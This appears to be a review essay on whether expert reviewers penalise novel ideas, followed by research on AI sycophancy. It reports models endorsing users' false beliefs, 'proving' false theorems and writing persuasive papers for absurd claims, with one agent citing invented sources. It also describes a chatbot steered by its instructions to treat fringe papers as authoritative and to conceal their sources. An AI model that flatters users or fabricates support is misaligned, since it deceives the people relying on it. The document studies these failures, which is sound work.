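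Many of the rejections in the collection had little to do with whether the work was correct. Editors and referees misjudged its importance or had no room to print it. *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's paper on the citric acid cycle, the reactions by which cells extract energy from food, because it already had enough letters for seven or eight weeks. It offered to keep the paper until there was room, but Krebs sent it to another journal, which printed it within two months. A biochemistry journal rejected Arne Tiselius's method for separating proteins as too "physical", and a referee thought the first results from the scanning tunnelling microscope were "not interesting enough".

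Other cases are closer to false rejection. A referee for *Physical Review Letters* argued that superfluid helium-3 could not do what its discoverers suggested, and all three of *Nature*'s referees attacked Thomas Cech for writing that RNA can act as a catalyst. Some objections were right. One journal rejected Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect, an odd behaviour of electrons in strong magnetic fields, because a referee had found mistakes in it. Frank Macfarlane Burnet had a paper returned for lack of experimental support and then collected more data. Campanario acknowledges such cases but considers most of his examples genuine resistance. That seems generous, since many of the rejections were about interest or fit with the journal.

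He also states that his sample is not systematic and that the results do not generalise to all laureates. More than 500 people had won a science Nobel by then, so 24 is less than 5% of them. The true share is probably higher, since not every laureate writes about old rejections. But even a perfect count would only give the chance that a prizewinning idea had been rejected, whereas the engineer wants to know the chance that a rejected idea is right.

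The chance that a rejected idea is right equals the number of rejected ideas that were right divided by the total number of rejected ideas. Lists of vindicated papers supply part of the first number but don't show the second. A list of 24 such papers would look the same whether journals had rejected 48 papers in all, which would make the chance 50%, or 240,000, which would make it 0.01%. Slavov Lab's *Papers that triumphed over their rejections* (2014) includes only papers that became exceptionally influential, so it leaves out every paper that deserved rejection.

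The count of correct ideas is also incomplete. Someone who was right, was rejected and gave up does not appear on any list unless another person later made the same discovery and a historian noticed. Because the lists omit both correct and wrong ideas, nobody can work out the proportion of each from the lists alone.

By Bayes' rule, rejection makes an idea more likely to be correct only if experts reject correct ideas more often than wrong ones. No list of vindicated papers shows that they do, though people who cite Wegener often treat rejection as a mildly good sign because great ideas meet resistance. In the invented example of 1,000 proposals, 5 are correct. Suppose experts are so hostile to novelty that they reject 90% of the correct proposals and 99% of the wrong ones. The rejected pile then holds 4.5 correct proposals and about 985 wrong ones, so about 0.45% of it is correct, compared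 with 0.5% of all the proposals.

To get better figures, researchers would have to follow every paper in a complete set of submissions to its outcome, including those since forgotten. Campanario suggests searching the archives of journals that rejected future laureates, though he expects confidentiality to make this difficult. Even with access to those archives, someone would have to check the rejected papers that never became famous.

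## Do human reviewers penalise new ideas?

Some funders and journals have let researchers examine whole batches of submissions, including those that reviewers disliked. These batches are much better evidence of how experts treat new ideas than lists of vindicated papers are. Reviewers' treatment of new ideas also matters for AI research assistants, because developers train AI judges partly on human reviews and score them by how well they agree with human reviewers, so a judge that agreed perfectly would share any prejudice the reviewers had.

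Most of these studies use keywords or citations to measure novelty, which is how far a piece of work departs from earlier work. Novelty differs from unconventionality. A proposal to look for a familiar hormone in an organ where nobody has looked for it is novel, but specialists may not object to it. Continental drift was no longer novel by 1950, but most American geologists still thought it was wrong.

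### Proposals that have no results yet

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) report an experiment they ran inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for short proposals on endocrine (hormone-related) disease and received 150. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and gave each 15 randomly chosen proposals. The evaluators scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

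To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team calculated what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. With other features held equal, a straight-line fit puts the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel. The straight line is a bit misleading, because scores at first rose with novelty and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012) reports an earlier analysis in which the penalty looks smaller. There, one standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal by about 7 places in a ranking of 150.

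The main weakness is that the team could not assign novelty at random, as it could evaluators, so novel proposals might differ from the others in ways that nobody measured. The team controlled for topic, length, references and the author's publication record, but it had complete data on these only for proposals from inside the university, so the estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 evaluations.

Random assignment gives firmer support to the experiment's other main finding, that evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. The gap between the nearest and the most distant evaluators was about one point. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more problems. They found no sign that experts were especially hard on novel proposals in their own area, as they should have been if they were protecting their field from newcomers' ideas. If specialists do notice more problems,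 people who take an unconventional idea to experts in a neighbouring field may get a more favourable review because those experts can't see what is wrong with it.

Reviewers' scores can depend heavily on a proposal's weaknesses. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, recruited 605 scientists who had reviewed grants for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or in the NIH style. Each scientist read two short summaries of invented proposals. One had no weaknesses, and the other had a risky method, a less proven investigator or both. Both summaries described the work's significance and innovation in the same way. Most reviewers scored the riskier proposal worse: 65% when the investigator was the weakness, 79% when the method was, and 88% when both were.

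A proposal with the same promise and more ways to fail is worse, so those percentages don't show a bias. When a proposal had no weaknesses, each point a reviewer took off for innovation roughly doubled the odds of a worse overall score, but this link disappeared when the method was risky. Apparently, reviewers who had found a way for the project to fail no longer gave much weight to how innovative it was.

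Gallo and Schmaling suggest that the reviewers had more specific information about the risks than about the benefits. The summary explained that toxic effects in the first stage would prevent the later stages, but described the project's benefit only as high potential for impact. Real proposals often have the same imbalance, since it is easier to describe a flaw in next year's experiment than a treatment that may exist in twenty years. The study is limited because fewer than 8% of the invited scientists took part, participants read a summary of 300 to 400 words rather than a proposal, and the experiment varied risk, not novelty.

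Real panels seem to behave similarly. Oxley (2025), in *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review*, observed 75 grant panels over three years and interviewed 82 of their members. Panellists focused more on faults than on potential, and discussion strengthened this tendency. It was also stronger when the instructions equated a top score with a faultless proposal. Scarce funding had the same effect, because panellists then saw their job as finding reasons to eliminate people. These observations can explain how a penalty might arise, but they can't show how many good proposals were rejected.

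Some of the caution may come from how funders combine scores rather than from what scientists want. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, found that scientists choosing which proposals to fund valued disagreement among the reviewers as well as a high average score, and that those who knew the subject best valued disagreement most. A funder that ranks proposals by average score ignores this preference. Carson and colleagues estimate that accounting for it would change the marginal funding decisions for about 10% of projects.

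*Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research?* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) examined applicants for European Research Council grants. It used the novelty of their earlier publications, not of their proposals, as a sign that they took risks. Applicants with a record of novel work won grants less often than others, especially early in their careers. This was true even of those who had written a paper among the 1% most cited in their field.

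### Grant renewals

The largest study, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025), separates risk from novelty and gets opposite results for the two. It examined 103,164 funding cycles of the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. Scientists can apply to renew the grant at the end of a cycle, and about 45% of cycles led to a renewal. The study compares renewal rates for the riskiest tenth and the safest tenth of grants, on four measures of risk.

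| Measure of risk | What it captures | Renewal rate of riskiest tenth, compared with safest |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Gap between the grant's most cited and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the grant's work without citing its sources | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Share of keyword pairs that are new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
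| Standing out | Share of keyword pairs that no comparable grant-holder used | 4.0 points lower |

On every measure, more than half of the gap between the safest and riskiest grants is between the safest and those in the middle. For disruption, the safest grants did 8.9 points better than those in the middle, while the riskiest did only 2.2 points worse. Reviewers therefore seem to reward caution at least as much as they penalise risk. The most disruptive grants of all did somewhat better than those just below them.

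More novel grants, by contrast, were renewed more often, and the reward for novelty was about as large as the penalty for risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that novelty and risk are different, citing the bacterial theory of ulcers, which was very novel but fairly simple to test. They measured novelty by counting keyword pairs that had first appeared in PubMed within the previous three years, so a grant on a fashionable new topic would score well, whereas Boudreau's team, in the medical school experiment, counted pairs that nobody had ever used. The three-year window does not seem to explain the result, however, because a one-year window gave a similar one.

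The study can't show that risk caused the lower renewal rates. It covers only grants that had already won funding once, so the riskiest proposals may never have entered the data. Some investigators may not have applied for renewal, though most probably did. The study also measures risk indirectly, from the papers that the first grant produced. A grant with extreme outcomes has, by definition, at least one poorly cited paper, so reviewers may have been reacting to weak work rather than ambition. The gaps in renewal rates remained after controls for the number and quality of the papers, although some shrank.

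### Finished papers

Journals appear to treat novelty more favourably. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022) describes a study by Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, who obtained confidential review data from 49 journals. The data covered 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* between 2013 and 2018, and 6,785 submitted in 2018 to 47 journals from the Institute of Physics. Across the journals, editors accepted the more novel manuscripts more often, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic. Reviewers did not disagree more about novel work.

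Karim Lakhani co-authored the journal study and had also worked on the medical school experiment, so the opposite results probably don't reflect a difference in outlook between rival camps. The journal study has its own weakness, because scientists choose where to send their papers, and one with a novel result that looks doubtful may not try *Cell* at all. Teplitskiy also describes the favoured work as novel research well situated in the existing literature, which would exclude most of what people send to physicists about the vacuum.

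Journals still reject papers that later prove influential. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, of which 808 were eventually published. The three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. The journals accepted only 62 manuscripts, though, and picking 62 of the 808 at random would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. Reviewers had some ability to identify influential papers, since those they scored higher tended to be cited more. The study did not measure novelty, so it can't show whether the 14 papers were rejected for being new. But it started from a full set of submissions, unlike Campanario's collection of Nobel-winning work that journals had once rejected.

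Reviewers might also fail to recognise important new ideas without penalising or rewarding novelty itself. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, comes close to this conclusion in a study of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference that publishes review scores for both accepted and rejected submissions. Huang compared the scores of submissions from 2017 to 2025 with how far each paper later changed the direction of research.

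The usual tool for this is the disruption index, which Azoulay and Greenblatt used for their second measure. It sorts later papers into three groups: those that cite the paper but none of its sources (f), those that cite both (b), and those that cite only the sources (k). The index is then

D = (f − b) / (f + b + k).

If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both the paper and its sources, and two cite only the sources, D is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. A score near 1 means that later authors treat the paper as a new starting point, and a score near −1 means that they treat it as an addition to older work.

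The index has several known faults. It counts only direct citations, so it misses influence that passes through intermediate papers, and the growth of reference lists over the years distorts it. A paper with hardly any references can score high simply because later papers have so few of those references to cite alongside it. When few papers in a data set cite each other, as at ICLR, scores cluster near 0 and 1. The index also doesn't measure whether a paper is right. Blondlot's first paper on N-rays might well have scored high, because the papers that followed it had little earlier work on the rays to cite.

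Huang therefore relied on a newer measure. An algorithm follows chains of citations and gives each paper two positions on a map of the field, one based on the work that led to it and one based on the work that followed. The further apart the two positions are, the more disruptive the paper is rated. The correlation between a paper's average review score and this measure was −0.003, effectively zero. Accepted and rejected papers had almost identical average disruptiveness, and 10.3% of the rejected papers were in the most disruptive tenth, compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones.

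If ICLR's reviewers were hostile to disruptive work, the correlation would be clearly negative, not zero. Review scores are also noisy, which would pull the correlation toward zero. Huang cites an experiment at another machine-learning conference in which two committees judged the same 166 papers and disagreed about 25.9% of them. The correlations also appear to cover only accepted papers, which removes most of the low scores and would weaken any real relationship.

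The comparison between accepted and rejected papers avoids that last problem, but about 71% of the rejected submissions never reappeared elsewhere, so any good ideas among them left almost no citations to measure. The measure also gives some odd results, such as ranking one award-winning paper on generative models at the 26th percentile. Huang suggests that reviewers may be selecting for rigour and immediate contribution, which need not predict a change of direction in the field, and doesn't conclude that peer review has failed.

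### Before and after the results

The studies seem to conflict less when grouped by the stage of review. Reviewers penalised novelty most clearly in the medical school experiment, where they had only a plan to judge, and rewarded it most clearly at journals, where they had results. Teplitskiy suggests that novel ideas may do worse at the earlier stage because it is much less certain that they will work.

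Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, used a mathematical model to study how the timing of review affects which questions scientists choose. Review of completed research favours surprising results, so scientists who believe something their colleagues doubt can gain by testing it, because they expect the result to surprise those colleagues. Review of proposals removes this advantage, because the colleagues judge the proposal by their own beliefs and do not expect a surprise.

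The difference can be large, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a researcher gives an unconventional idea a 60% chance of being right, while the reviewers give it 5%. Both agree that a positive result would be worth 10 units to science and a negative one 1 unit. The researcher expects the project to yield 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 units, but the reviewers expect 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45. If a routine project would yield 3 units, the reviewers will fund that instead. They choose it because they think the unconventional idea is probably wrong, not because they are prejudiced against novelty, and they would welcome a positive result if somebody brought them one.

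Selection probably widens the contrast between journals and grant panels. Journals mostly receive the novel projects that worked, because people who get no result often have nothing to submit. Grant panels also judge the ones that will fail. Journals could therefore appear friendlier to novelty even if the same people reviewed for both and applied the same standards.

The renewals only partly fit this account. Reviewers of a renewal have seen the results of the first grant but still have to judge work that hasn't been done. The reward for novelty makes sense if it went to novel work that had already succeeded. The penalty for risk is harder to explain this way, since the risky work was finished too. Journals and funders also differ in other ways, such as how much they want to attract attention, and none of these studies followed the same ideas through both kinds of review. An AI assistant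 asked about an untested hypothesis is in much the same position as the grant panel.

### Is the penalty a mistake?

Novel projects may get lower scores because they are less likely to succeed. Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence from patents that new combinations of technologies are less successful on average, although their results vary more and include more breakthroughs. They accept that their experiment can't rule out this explanation. If it is right, a reviewer who marks down the most novel proposals is following Bayes' rule by taking into account their low base rate of success.

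A higher failure rate alone does not justify the discount, however, because the value of the successes matters too. Suppose that ordinary projects succeed half of the time and each success is worth 2 units, for an average of 1. If novel projects succeed only 5% of the time but each success is worth 30 units, their average is 1.5, and they deserve higher scores. If each success is worth 10 units, their average is 0.5, and the discount is correct. A funder with hundreds of projects can accept many failures in exchange for a few large successes. Nobody has good figures for what those successes are worth, so the argument that the discount is rational is plausible but unproven.

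Two details from the medical school study count weakly against it. In the 2012 analysis, doubts about feasibility could account for only a minority of the penalty on novel proposals, so reviewers were not simply predicting failure. The team also argues that if novel projects were more variable, their scores should have varied more, and they did not. This second argument isn't convincing, because reviewers score the result they expect on average, and several reviewers can agree that a project is unlikely to succeed.

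Azoulay and Greenblatt tested the question more directly. They reasoned that funders should be most tolerant of risk when they know least about a project's potential value, as with new investigators and new topics. But the penalty for risk was generally larger for new investigators. It was also larger for more novel work on two of the four measures, pivoting and standing out, with no clear difference on the other two. Reviewers might reasonably reply that a beginner's risky project is more likely to fail than a veteran's. Azoulay and Greenblatt's reasoning also assumes that riskier research brings larger rewards when it succeeds, which they did not test.

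Their other test used the grants that were renewed. If reviewers hold risky projects to a higher standard, the risky ones that pass should turn out better than the safe ones that pass. Patents cited papers from the riskier renewed grants more often on all four measures, although the result for extreme outcomes reversed once they controlled for earlier productivity. This is the best evidence that the penalty is too large, but it compares averages. A few large successes could raise the average for risky grants even if the ones that just missed renewal were worthless, and those are the grants a more generous panel would add. Patent citations also measure usefulness to industry, which is only part of what the NIH pays for.

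Even if reviewers mark down novel proposals by the right amount, this only raises the threshold for those proposals. It doesn't help reviewers tell correct ideas, such as Marshall's bacterial explanation of ulcers, from mistaken ones, such as Blondlot's N-rays. To measure how well reviewers make that distinction, researchers would have to know which of the novel ideas were correct.

None of these studies checks whether the ideas were correct. They record scores, renewals, acceptances, citations and patents, and a wrong idea can do well on any of these for a while. Some of the medical school proposals that lost points for novelty may have been right and others nonsense, but nobody has published a count. The studies can therefore show that reviewers penalise novelty or risk, but not how often they reject correct ideas. An AI judge trained to predict reviewers' scores will probably learn to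 mark down very novel proposals too, and its agreement with reviewers will look like accuracy even if those proposals deserved higher scores.

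## Do AI assistants endorse ideas that are wrong?

Human judgements shape ordinary chatbots as well as AI judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people choose which of two answers they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they chose. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model can become sycophantic without anyone intending it.

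### How training on approval produces agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of this process. Developers start by fitting a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score r, to the raters' choices. In the most widely used version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

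P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a user says something false, and raters choose between an answer that agrees and one that corrects the error. If they pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time, its score ends up about 0.2 higher than the other's.

Developers then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. In an idealised form, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

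old probability × e^(βr),

where β measures how hard the training pushes. Say the model agreed with the false statement 20% of the time before this training. With a score gap of 0.2, it will agree about 23% of the time if β is 1, 40% if β is 5, and 65% if β is 10. These figures are invented, but they show how a slight bias among raters can become a strong habit in the model.

By the same formula, if raters prefer corrections, the gap is negative and training makes the model less sycophantic. Agreement also stays rare if the model almost never agreed to begin with. A model that agreed 0.1% of the time would still agree less than 1% of the time at a β of 10. A model may well be that sure about the boiling point of water, but probably not about a forty-page theory of the vacuum that nobody has discussed before.

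*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with safety evaluations, therefore cautions that the mathematics doesn't show that RLHF always increases sycophancy, since the direction of the effect depends on the comparison data. The data often seem to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues found such gaps common in their experiments, and *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's comparison data, in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

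Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep training from making the model agree with false statements more often. If the penalty also applied when users were right, it would encourage the model to reject correct ideas.

### How a long conversation adds to the problem

A chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation, including its own earlier praise. An engineer may ask a neutral question about his formula in his first message, but by the tenth it will be obvious what he hopes to hear.

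Batista and Griffiths show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) that a chatbot can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly, without saying anything false, by selecting which evidence to give him. For example, a user might find two theories, A and B, equally likely. Some observations are four times as likely under A as under B, and others the reverse. He happens to settle on A and asks for more evidence. An unbiased source would report observations from the world, so if B were true, he would soon see signs of it. A sycophantic chatbot instead gives him the observations one would expect if A were true. If he treats them as independent evidence, three observations that favour A take him from even odds to 64 to 1, or about 98%, whether or not A is true.

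Among a thousand such users, about half would settle on A and half on B, and the chatbot would support each user's choice. Nearly all would become almost certain, but only about half would be right, the same share as before they asked. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that, averaged over the hypotheses a user might have picked, the chatbot's evidence doesn't change the probability of each hypothesis. Any user who doesn't know how the chatbot chose its examples can become overconfident this way, even one who isn't vain or biased.

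The researchers tested the idea on 557 people with a puzzle that psychologists have used since 1960. Participants learned that the sequence 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule and had to guess the rule. Here the rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it. Between rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The researchers varied the model's instructions.

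| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm every guess. A fifth version was told to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Flattery may therefore do less harm than a one-sided choice of examples, although each group had only about a hundred people and the differences among the low figures are small. More people also dropped out of the random group before the final rating, so its fall in confidence is less certain than it looks in the table. Participants had little at stake in the puzzle,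 whereas the engineer has spent years on his theory. If he asks for more support for his formula, a chatbot can keep finding arithmetically correct numerical coincidences without ever mentioning how many other formulas would fit equally well.

### What happens in real conversations

The same pattern appears in actual use. *Who's in Charge?*, which describes users being told "you've solved it" about famous problems, covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers had another model rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, and it rated 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, as severe. In a severe case, for example, Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information.

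That figure doesn't show how often Claude tells someone with a wrong theory that it is right. Most of the 1.5 million conversations were about other things, and about 40% of them concerned software. To estimate the rate of false approval, one would have to divide by the number of people who brought Claude a wrong theory, which the study doesn't count.

Its account of how these conversations go wrong is more useful. Among conversations rated moderate or severe, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare. Users usually asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it, and few checked what they were told against reality. In most groups of similar conversations, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

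Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they had visibly adopted a false belief. If a developer trained a model on these ratings, the process that Shapira and colleagues describe would make the problem worse. But that outcome isn't inevitable. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to choose among up to 32 answers to deliberately difficult prompts barely changed the rate of harmful answers, so it neither increased nor reduced sycophancy much.

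People who think they have made a breakthrough with a chatbot's help are often told to open a fresh session with a different model and present the work as someone else's. This makes sense because it removes both the conversation history and the sign of what the user hopes to hear. It works less well if the user takes the criticism back to the first chatbot, which may well explain it away.

### Sycophancy or uncertainty?

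A model may give way to a user because it doesn't know the answer, rather than because it is sycophantic. To separate the two causes, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly (100 times for most models and 50 for GPT-5.4, the most advanced of them). They counted a model as certain if it gave the same answer every time. They then suggested a different, wrong answer and let the model keep its choice or switch.

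Guo and colleagues count a model as certain if its answers are consistent, whether or not they are correct, and use the term "pure sycophancy" only for cases where a model was certain and switched anyway. Depending on the subject, the models gave way on average in 10% to 29% of cases when they were certain and in 30% to 40% when they were not. GPT-5.4's rate rose with uncertainty from 5.5% to 21.9% in economics, but only from 16.6% to 18.1% in medical diagnosis.

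Sycophancy and uncertainty need different remedies. A developer can reduce pure sycophancy by changing what training rewards, but an uncertain model needs more knowledge or a way to check. When a judge is uncertain, giving some weight to another person's opinion may even be reasonable. Models also accepted the user's answer more often when it was plausible and when the user seemed to be an expert. A long technical document in the right style makes its claims seem plausible and its author seem expert, even if the author is wrong and has no expertise.

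These were multiple-choice exam questions in medicine, economics and business. Mathematical proofs are closer to research, and whether a theorem is false doesn't depend on what specialists think. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) had a model turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into 501 plausible but false statements. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then checked and refined them. One problem was to find all functions on very large whole numbers that satisfy a certain equation. The altered version was to prove that a function other than zero satisfies it, when none does.

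The researchers gave the false statements to eleven models and counted how often each one offered a proof instead of noticing the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best but still "proved" 28.5% of them, compared with 33.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Many of these errors came from a lack of ability. On the problems that required a full proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version 47.2% of the time if it had failed to solve the original, and 20.8% of the time if it had solved it. The second figure is more worrying because the model could do the mathematics in those cases and still went along with the user about one time in five.

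Petrov and colleagues argue that the models' behaviour is sycophancy rather than honest error. As evidence, they report that one of the weaker models, Qwen3-4B, tried to disprove the same false statements 97.7% of the time when asked to. But this is weak evidence that the model could recognise the statements as false, because a model that could not tell would also attempt whichever proof or disproof it was asked for. Either way, the engineer would get a confident argument for the conclusion he requested.

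In a further experiment, the researchers simulated a previous turn of conversation in which the model itself had proposed the false theorem, then asked it for a proof. GPT-5 was largely unaffected, but the weaker models accepted up to 15.6 percentage points more false theorems than before. A research assistant that builds on its own suggestions could therefore be misled by them, even if the user never proposes anything false.

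Some simple measures reduced the problem. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check whether a statement was correct before trying to prove it cut its rate by 34.4 percentage points. Repeated self-checking combined with a warning about sycophancy lowered Qwen3-4B's rate from 55.5% to 32.1%. Further training on examples of good behaviour lowered it only to 50.9%, but also made the model slightly better at solving the original problems. Asking models how confident they were hardly helped.

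All eleven models date from 2025. Those that were better at math tended to accept fewer false theorems, so current models probably do better on competition problems. But the errors were concentrated on problems that exceeded a model's ability. Some problems will still be too hard for stronger models, and checking a claimed breakthrough in physics is likely to be one of them.

### Research agents and pseudoscience

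Besides agreeing with a theory, an AI agent can run calculations, draw figures and write a paper to support it. *PseudoBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two universities, tests whether agents will do this for plainly absurd claims. It uses 200 claims that were "not even wrong", such as designs for perpetual motion machines, chosen from material on Wikipedia and a Chinese forum for amateur science. Each came with a few sentences of supposed evidence.

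The researchers gave these claims to seven agents. Six ran on GPT-5.4, including OpenAI's Codex and three systems built for research. The seventh, Claude Code, ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The agents' average time to complete a report ranged from three and a half to fourteen minutes, and they almost never refused outright. Claude Code refused most often, at 4%. It also cited the most sources, about ten per report, of which roughly 9% appeared to be invented.

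GPT-5.4 then graded each report for its quality as a paper, faithfulness to the claim and persuasiveness. The average of these three grades is a "hazard" score out of 100, and an agent's resistance is 100 minus its hazard. The most resistant agent, OpenClaw, scored 27.4 for resistance, and the least resistant, Claude Code, scored 15.4. A human grader who read 100 of Codex's reports gave very similar marks, so the low scores do not seem to result from unusual grading by GPT-5.4.

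The resistance score is harsher than it sounds, however, because a well-made paper counts as hazardous whatever it concludes. An agent that wrote a flawless paper refuting every claim would get a hazard of 100 for quality and 0 for the other two grades, so its resistance would be only 67. The scores are therefore better for comparing agents than for estimating how often they were fooled.

The instructions matter even more. The researchers told agents to favour methods that supported the claim and not to "turn the task into an external truth-checking exercise". Nobody asked the agents whether the claim was true, so the test measures compliance much more than belief. When the researchers removed these instructions and tested Codex again, the share of reports that abandoned or reversed the claim rose from 7.0% to 48.5%, and the persuasiveness grade fell from about 74 to about 20.

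*PseudoBench* counts the other 51.5% of Codex's reports as support for pseudoscience, even under neutral instructions. That figure is probably too high, because a report counted as rejecting the claim only if it got the lowest possible score for preserving it. Some of the reports counted as support may have weakened the claim considerably. Even so, Codex wrote up many absurd claims without being told to support them.

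Agents also preserved claims in some subjects more than in others. On a scale of 0 to 100, they scored about 74 for preserving mystical and mathematical claims and about 86 for claims in physics, engineering and earth science. The researchers suggest that mystical claims are obviously outside science and that agents can check mathematical ones by calculation, whereas physics claims offer formulas and models to elaborate on and are often hard to refute quickly. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, a theory of the vacuum built around a formula is close to the kind of claim that agents preserve most.

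The benchmark deliberately leaves out frontier hypotheses and live controversies. This makes the right answer clear for every item, but the test can't detect whether an agent wrongly rejects correct ideas. An agent that refused to work on any unusual idea would look ideal.

### A chatbot with ten fringe papers

Collins and colleagues ran an experiment on the fine structure constant, which the engineer claims to have explained. They uploaded ten papers about it from viXra, the repository for work outside the mainstream, to a customised version of ChatGPT running on GPT-5.1. They told the chatbot to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. They built a second chatbot in the same way from ten papers on gravitational waves. They did not alter the model itself, and choosing the papers took about ten hours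 for each subject.

Two experts marked the answers out of ten for correctness. On both subjects, the ordinary GPT-5.1 scored between 6 and 10, and the customised versions scored between 0 and 2. On gravitational waves, the averages were about 7.9 and 1.4. When asked whether a deeper law could explain the fine structure constant, the customised chatbot simply answered yes. The ordinary chatbot answered that no law had done so yet but one probably would, and the experts gave this answer a 10 and a 6.

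Its full answer listed ten derivations of the constant, based on ideas such as sphere packing, the golden ratio, knots in spacetime and a number from chaos theory, and presented them as agreeing that the constant follows from deeper laws. A specialist would have noticed that the derivations are rivals. If ten unrelated theories can all produce roughly the same number, producing it is easy and supports none of them. A specialist would also have noticed that one of the ten gets the number wrong, putting the inverse of the constant at about 136.85 when the measured value is about 137.04. The three non-physicists on the team could not have told the good answers from the bad ones without their colleagues' help.

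A chatbot told to trust bad papers will give bad answers, so the experiment mainly shows how easily someone could mislead the public on purpose. But a user can create nearly the same conditions by accident, as the engineer does when he uploads his own papers and asks a model to work within his framework.

Collins and colleagues argue more broadly that a language model lacks the long contact with other experts that teaches specialists what not to read. They say it usually gives mainstream answers about science because mainstream texts outnumber the others, so a change in that balance could change its answers.

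Another of their tests supports this. They asked several models to write a paper reporting that LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, had discovered a black hole of 1,000 solar masses orbiting a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two noticed that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the system's gravitational waves would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. As with *PseudoBench*, the models were asked to write a paper rather than assess one, so some might have caught these errors if asked to look for them.

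The ordinary chatbot did fairly well on both subjects without ever having spent time with physicists, which counts somewhat against the argument. But the questions were about settled matters, where repeating the majority view is enough. With a new theory, there is either no majority view or only a general presumption against it.

Collins and colleagues anticipate the objection that some of the viXra papers may turn out to be right. They answer that their point would still hold, because somebody could secretly steer a chatbot towards whatever views a reader considers harmful. This is a fair defence of their claim about manipulation, but it does not help readers decide which outsider to believe, because a specialist who knows what not to read will also skip some correct papers.

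## Do AI assistants push new proposals toward consensus?

Codex wrote up absurd claims when researchers had it do the writing, but the same kind of model might still discourage someone who asks it to score a good unconventional idea or give advice on it. Discussions of AI review often conflate three effects that could cause this. A model might score novel ideas lower than familiar ones of equal merit, give nearly every idea a middling score, or suggest revisions that make a proposal more ordinary.

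To see why the difference matters, suppose three proposals deserve 2, 5 and 9 out of 10, and the best is also the most unconventional. A judge that penalises novelty might score them 2, 5 and 4, putting the best proposal behind a routine one. A judge that compresses its scores might give them 6, 6.5 and 7. A funder with money for one proposal would still choose the best, but the person who submitted the worst sees a 6 and feels encouraged. An adviser that suggests conventional revisions does harm that changing the threshold can't undo, because the best proposal has already become a different, more conventional one by the time anyone scores it.

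### Lower scores for disruptive and critical papers

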